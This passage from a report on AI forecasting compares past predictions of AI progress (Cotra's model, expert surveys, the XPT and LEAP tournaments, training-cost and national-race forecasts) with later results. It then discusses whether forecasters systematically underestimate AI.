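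Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones such as matching AlexNet. Without Cotra's downward adjustment, the forecast would have had effective compute growing about 4.7-fold a year, still less than half the later estimate. The later estimate is uncertain too, but even if algorithms had only doubled in efficiency each year, effective compute would have grown 7.2-fold a year, twice the rate actually forecast. When Crox put the newer growth rates into Davidson's version of the model, its median date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

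Cotra had written that, of her model's four main parts, she spent the least time on algorithmic progress. Her model also used a single growth rate, though a range would have shown how uncertain the result was. It gave AGI less than a 10% chance of arriving by the date Astral Codex Ten gives as the current median.

A reader in the Astral Codex Ten comments suggested instead that social pressure may have favoured a respectable date around 2050, in which case Cotra would have adjusted some other input if she had got this one right. Alexander replied that she had hardly any other studies to choose from. The reader pointed out that Cotra's 2022 update made about five changes that shortened her forecast, none of them simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. Both explanations fit the facts, but a better study would fix only a bad input, not a forecaster's habit of adjusting the model until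 the answer sounds reasonable.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a high-school essay. About seven years later, Alexander graded their median dates in *Through a Glass Darkly*. Six were too early and six too late. Only one milestone fell outside the researchers' 90% range. They had been very confident that AI would by then have beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, but it hadn't. Their median date for the high-school essay was 2023, which Alexander counts as correct.

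This is the best result in the record for forecasts more than five years ahead, but it now looks worse than it did when Alexander graded it. He could count only milestones that AI had already reached or that were due by then. The researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 2066. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, according to Todd, so the forecast date was about 40 years too late.

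Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022, and the forecasts were much worse. AI reached nine of the milestones earlier than the researchers expected, including eight that they had given less than a 10% chance of being reached so soon. AI had already reached three of the nine before the survey. For example, an AI beat top poker players in 2019, but the median forecast for that milestone was 2027. ChatGPT reached five more about three months after the survey, though the researchers had expected those to take 4 to 10 years.

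Alexander thinks many respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever year they are asked. Between the two surveys, six years apart, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later. If people always say "about six years" for a task of medium difficulty, they will look accurate if progress happens to take six years but will be far off if it takes three months. The researchers also ranked tasks poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which they expected AI to master them and the actual order.

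A December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers was further off. According to Todd, their median date for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI agents' computer-checked solution to a Millennium Problem.

### Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts

In mid-2021, the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Its questions included the best AI scores in June 2022 on MMLU and on MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. Planned Obsolescence, a blog by Cotra, compares the forecasts with the results. The last column shows each forecast's skill, calculated for this report from absolute errors.

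| Benchmark | Earlier best score | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Skill against no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | About 7% | 13% | 50% | 0.14 |
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% | 0.54 |

The forecast for MATH was hardly better than assuming no progress. The forecasters thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely. Steinhardt knew the field, but his own forecast was even lower.

Steinhardt learned from the miss, and his July 2022 forecasts for June 2023 were closer. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) reports that the best MATH score, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the best MMLU score, 86.4%, was at the 66th, so both were near the middle of his range. The Metaculus crowd was about as well calibrated, while the Hypermind superforecasters again underestimated progress, according to Sarma and colleagues. Two benchmarks are too few to show that Steinhardt had become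 a reliable forecaster, but they do show that not everyone repeated the previous year's mistake.

Metaculus's tournament on AI progress included long-range questions, which could eventually provide a better test, but the most useful accuracy figures so far pool questions of all time horizons. Alexander cites an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The community's forecasts beat a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened, but their advantage was smaller for AI questions (0.88) than for all questions (1.25). AI may be harder to forecast, or Metaculus may ask harder questions about it.

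### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, tried to persuade each other, and updated their forecasts. Of the 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025, so the results cover horizons of up to about three years.

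Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to four AI outcomes that then occurred:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
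| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The experts did better on all four, but they were also surprised. Superforecasters' general skill didn't carry over to these AI questions.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median forecast may have beaten the no-change formula, but it did not beat the trend formula.

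That comparison somewhat favours the formulas, because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Even so, if expert judgement adds nothing to a trend line over three years, a forecaster who uses it over five needs to explain why it would help.

Accurate forecasters in the tournament also disagreed about longer-term risks. Short-term accuracy had close to zero correlation with estimates of each of the various long-term risks, so knowing who had been right about 2024 gave no reason to prefer one view of 2100 over another. More questions resolving in 2030 will show how well accuracy over two or three years predicts accuracy over eight.

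### Forecasts of training costs

XPT participants forecast how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by the end of 2024, a question directly relevant to AI races. The median forecasts were $35 million for superforecasters and $60 million for experts, according to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. Training costs had already passed $100 million in 2023, according to Collier.

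The two XPT groups' median forecasts for 2030, about $100 million and $180 million, look far worse. According to the State of AI Report (2026), a developer has since spent more than $1 billion on a single model, a year later than the report had predicted. Both medians are therefore already too low by a factor of at least five, with four years still to go.

The forecasters had sensible reasons to expect slower growth. Some noted that the largest training runs had cost around $10 million for several years, or that technology companies were cutting budgets in 2022. Others thought developers would run out of training data, and one team expected GPT-4 to be not much larger than DeepMind's Chinchilla model. But the forecasts gave little weight to the possibility that competition would push spending up. Discussion made the forecasts worse, since the experts had started out much higher and lowered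 their estimates after talking to the superforecasters, according to a reader's comment on Planned Obsolescence.

Metaculus users did better on a similar question. The first result for *Most expensive AI training run by year* was 39% above the community's median and within the middle half of its range. Metaculus lets people update their forecasts until a question closes, though, so they may have used information that the XPT forecasters couldn't have had in 2022.

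### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025. Every month it surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, and compares their forecasts with the public's. Most questions ask for values on several dates, often 2026, 2030 and 2040, so the same people will be scored on both short- and long-term forecasts.

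The first results suggest that the panel underestimated AI. In a survey that closed in December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

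The panel's forecast was about five years too slow, but the score is based on very few problems. A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved 5 of 15, so its true success rate on such problems could be anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The earlier leaders had solved only one each, but three different ones between them.

Todd, who is on the panel, compared several of its forecasts with results up to October 2026:

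| Quantity | Typical forecast | Todd's forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Below Todd's | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score, end of 2026 | 14% | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion a year (superforecasters) | Not directly comparable | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |
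| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | Range included the result | 5.7% |

The clearest miss was on FrontierMath, where Todd did not expect a score of 97% until 2030 and AI came close more than three years early. The revenue forecast was too low by a smaller margin, while Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

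Todd traces his errors to two causes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often forecast something between the old trend and the faster one, which then continued. He also misread the early growth of benchmark scores. If the share of problems solved doubles at a steady pace, the step from 2% to 4% takes as long as the step from 10% to 20%, but Todd treated the first step as similar to one from 10% to 12%.

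Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little visible effect on economic growth and employment by 2026. But the panel's forecast for data centres looks too low. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected the capacity of the world's hyperscale data centres to grow from 36 GW in 2024 to 92 GW by the end of 2030, or only 17% a year. AI data centres alone had about 30 GW at the start of 2026, and their capacity was roughly doubling each year.

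In January 2026, Cotra listed five tasks that she gave AI an 80% chance of completing by the end of the year and five that she gave a 20% chance. If she was well calibrated, AI should complete about five of the ten. In mid-August, Planned Obsolescence (2026) counted two clear successes, the hardest problem of that year's Mathematical Olympiad and a Pokémon game. A simple visual novel was probably a third. A paper fit for a top mathematics journal had happened "in spirit", because AI could prove the theorems but perhaps not write them up well enough. Organising a 100-guest wedding was still far off.

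AI reached four milestones in seven months, slightly ahead of schedule, since five were expected by the end of the year. Cotra estimates that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her estimate depends on two borderline grades, and AI models did much of the grading.

### Forecasts of who will lead

Far fewer forecasts name a country or a company. In 2019, the research firm Tortoise Intelligence published an index of AI capability in 54 countries and projected that China would overtake the United States in five to ten years (2024 to 2029) if current growth continued, according to the South China Morning Post's *Second-place China to overtake the US in global AI race*. At the end of 2025, the United States still led on the ECI and in ownership of computing power. The early end of the range was therefore wrong on those measures, but the forecast could still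 come true.

The projection would be difficult to score fairly because the index combines seven indicators, including talent, infrastructure, research and government strategy. China's rank on the index could therefore differ from its rank in model quality. The projection also came without probabilities, and it was conditional on growth continuing at the current rate, so a failure could be excused by saying that growth had changed.

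Overtaking dates are sensitive to growth rates too. A country with half the leader's score catches up in ten years if its score grows 7% a year faster than the leader's, and in five years if it grows 15% faster. Few composite indices are precise enough to distinguish those two growth rates.

The State of AI Report, by contrast, has graded its predictions every year since 2018. Through its 2026 edition, 33 of 69 predictions were right (48%), 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. Giving half credit for the partly right ones raises the rate to 57%. The report says its predictions can't fairly be compared with coin tosses because most of them concern unusual events. That is reasonable, but without a probability for each prediction, nobody can tell whether 48% is good.

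Of the four predictions on geopolitics from 2018 to 2024, one was a hit, one was partly right and two were misses. Four is too few to show that geopolitics is harder to predict. Of all the predictions in those years, 53% were hits. If each of the four had that same chance of being a hit, there would be a 27% chance of one hit or fewer.

One of the misses shows how much the horizon matters. In 2018 the report predicted that, within a year, access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It graded this as a miss in 2019, but chips were at the centre of US export controls by 2022. The same forecast with a five-year horizon would have succeeded.

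The report has also made several predictions about Chinese developers, which vary in how easy they are to check:

- **A Chinese laboratory makes a significant research breakthrough.** Two honest graders could easily disagree about what is significant.
- **An open alternative to OpenAI's o1 surpasses it on a range of reasoning benchmarks.** China's DeepSeek-R1 did so on three, according to State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, though o1 kept an edge elsewhere. The margins were tiny. On SWE-bench Verified, 49.2% against 48.9% is a difference of less than two problems out of 500.
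- **A Chinese laboratory overtakes the American ones on a major leaderboard.** Chinese models had reached the top five on LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes, but none had taken and held first place when the report last updated its assessment before the October 2026 grading.

The third prediction is the most useful because it has a date, names example leaderboards and describes a visible event. But under the explanation published later, a win should last through routine updates and be strong enough to affect how practitioners see the race. A model that came first for three days could count as a hit under the original wording and a miss under the later explanation.

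A difference of a few weeks can decide whether such forecasts come true. *2025 in AI predictions*, a grading of public forecasts, notes that DeepSeek V3.1 scored below OpenAI's o3 on the Artificial Analysis index. DeepSeek V3.2 scored about the same as o3 but was not released until the fourth quarter. The revision of ECI scores described earlier moved the same two models closer together, so the choice of index and the date it is read could matter as much as the quarter.

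Another race forecast failed more clearly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a 2024 essay that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that open models would fade as leading laboratories pulled ahead. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard named after the essay, marks three of its main predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and only the decline of open models as a clear miss. A comment on another review, *How did Leo do?*, puts the leading Chinese open models about three to six months behind the frontier. The miss matters for the essay's view of the race because anyone can download open models, including rivals that export controls were meant to hold back.

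*AI 2027* was more accurate on the gap between countries than on the gap between companies, according to the AI Futures Project's grading. *AI 2027* gave the most precise figures for these gaps of the forecasts here, but they describe a single scenario and have no probabilities attached. None of these race forecasts gave a probability distribution for a lead, so none can be scored with CRPS, and a table ranking the forecasters by accuracy would mean very little.

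### Do forecasters underestimate AI?

Todd concludes that almost everyone has underestimated recent progress, and most of the results above support this. The evidence is strong for benchmark scores, but weaker for AI in general than the number of missed forecasts suggests.

One reason is that underestimates show up sooner than overestimates. Suppose forecasters give median values for ten quantities in 2030 and are perfectly calibrated. Five quantities will end up above the medians and five below. If two rise so fast that they pass their 2030 medians by 2026, anyone who scores the forecasts then will find two underestimates and no overestimates. LEAP's programming forecast for 2030 was obviously too low within weeks, but a forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until the end of 2030.

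This can't explain FrontierMath, where the score reached nearly three times Todd's forecast for the same year. It also doesn't apply to the XPT questions that had reached their deadlines. Early grading can also produce the opposite error. In spring 2026, the scorecard in *Situational Awareness* showed AI revenue well behind Aschenbrenner's figure of roughly $100 billion a year. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached that amount in July.

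The choice of questions also affects how accurate forecasts appear. Researchers build new benchmarks from tasks that AI can't yet do but might do soon, and developers then work to improve their scores. Planned Obsolescence points out that Cotra chose her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. People who write about forecasts afterwards also tend to pick surprising ones. The fairest tests therefore use a full set of questions fixed in advance. The 2025 AI Digest survey did this, and Epoch AI found that most of the survey's median benchmark forecasts were close.

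Many of the misses also share a cause. The language models that surprised people on MATH also surprised them on MMLU and QuALITY. If the correlation among the XPT's four AI questions was 0.5, they provide about as much information as 1.6 independent questions. Faster progress after 2024 similarly caused Todd's misses on mathematics and programming, and probably some of the revenue growth.

The record may contain only about three separate surprises (language models in 2022, faster progress after 2024, and mathematics in 2026). If forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, the results would exceed the forecasts in all three of three independent cases one time in eight. The direction of the misses is therefore only moderate evidence of a lasting bias. Their size is stronger evidence that forecasters' ranges were too narrow, because people with well-calibrated ranges shouldn't often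 see results they had given a 2% chance, or a chance below 10%.

Many forecasts have also overestimated AI progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled predictions by prominent people, and four were wrong, all of them overestimates. Geoffrey Hinton suggested in 2016 that AI would make radiologists obsolete within about five years, and Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site collects the loudest predictions, so many of them will naturally be exaggerated. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a forecast that gave a 60% chance of an OpenAI reasoning model solving a Millennium Problem in 2025. That didn't happen, but OpenAI's computer-checked solution to one came the following year.

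Careful forecasters have also overestimated progress. The AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027* and found that progress had been slower than the scenario predicted. According to Planned Obsolescence, researchers surveyed in 2016 expected progress in games and robotics sooner than it came, and progress in language later. In the XPT, the forecasters who underestimated AI also overestimated climate technology. They predicted that machines would remove 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

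The climate forecasts and Kokotajlo's errors about chip factories fit the popular explanation that people underestimate software and overestimate anything that depends on factories, robots or public acceptance. But Kokotajlo rejects this as a general rule, because he expected only hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots by 2026, and far more do. Revenue and training costs, which depend on customers and construction, also grew faster than most people forecast.

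Surveys and superforecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress, while company leaders and dramatic scenarios have more often overestimated it. Todd suggests that people would have done quite well by assuming that whatever company leaders predicted within six months would take six to eighteen. This rule is fitted to 18 months of rapid progress, so it could fail badly if progress slows.

Raising every AI forecast by a fixed amount to correct for all this would be a mistake. Steinhardt's second round shows that forecasters can adjust after a surprise, and adding a correction to forecasts that already include one would push them too high. Forecasts of national leads need even more care, because faster progress everywhere doesn't widen a gap. If forecasters put the best American and Chinese models at 170 and 164 on the ECI and both score 10 points higher, both forecasts were too low, but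 the forecast of a 6-point lead was exactly right.
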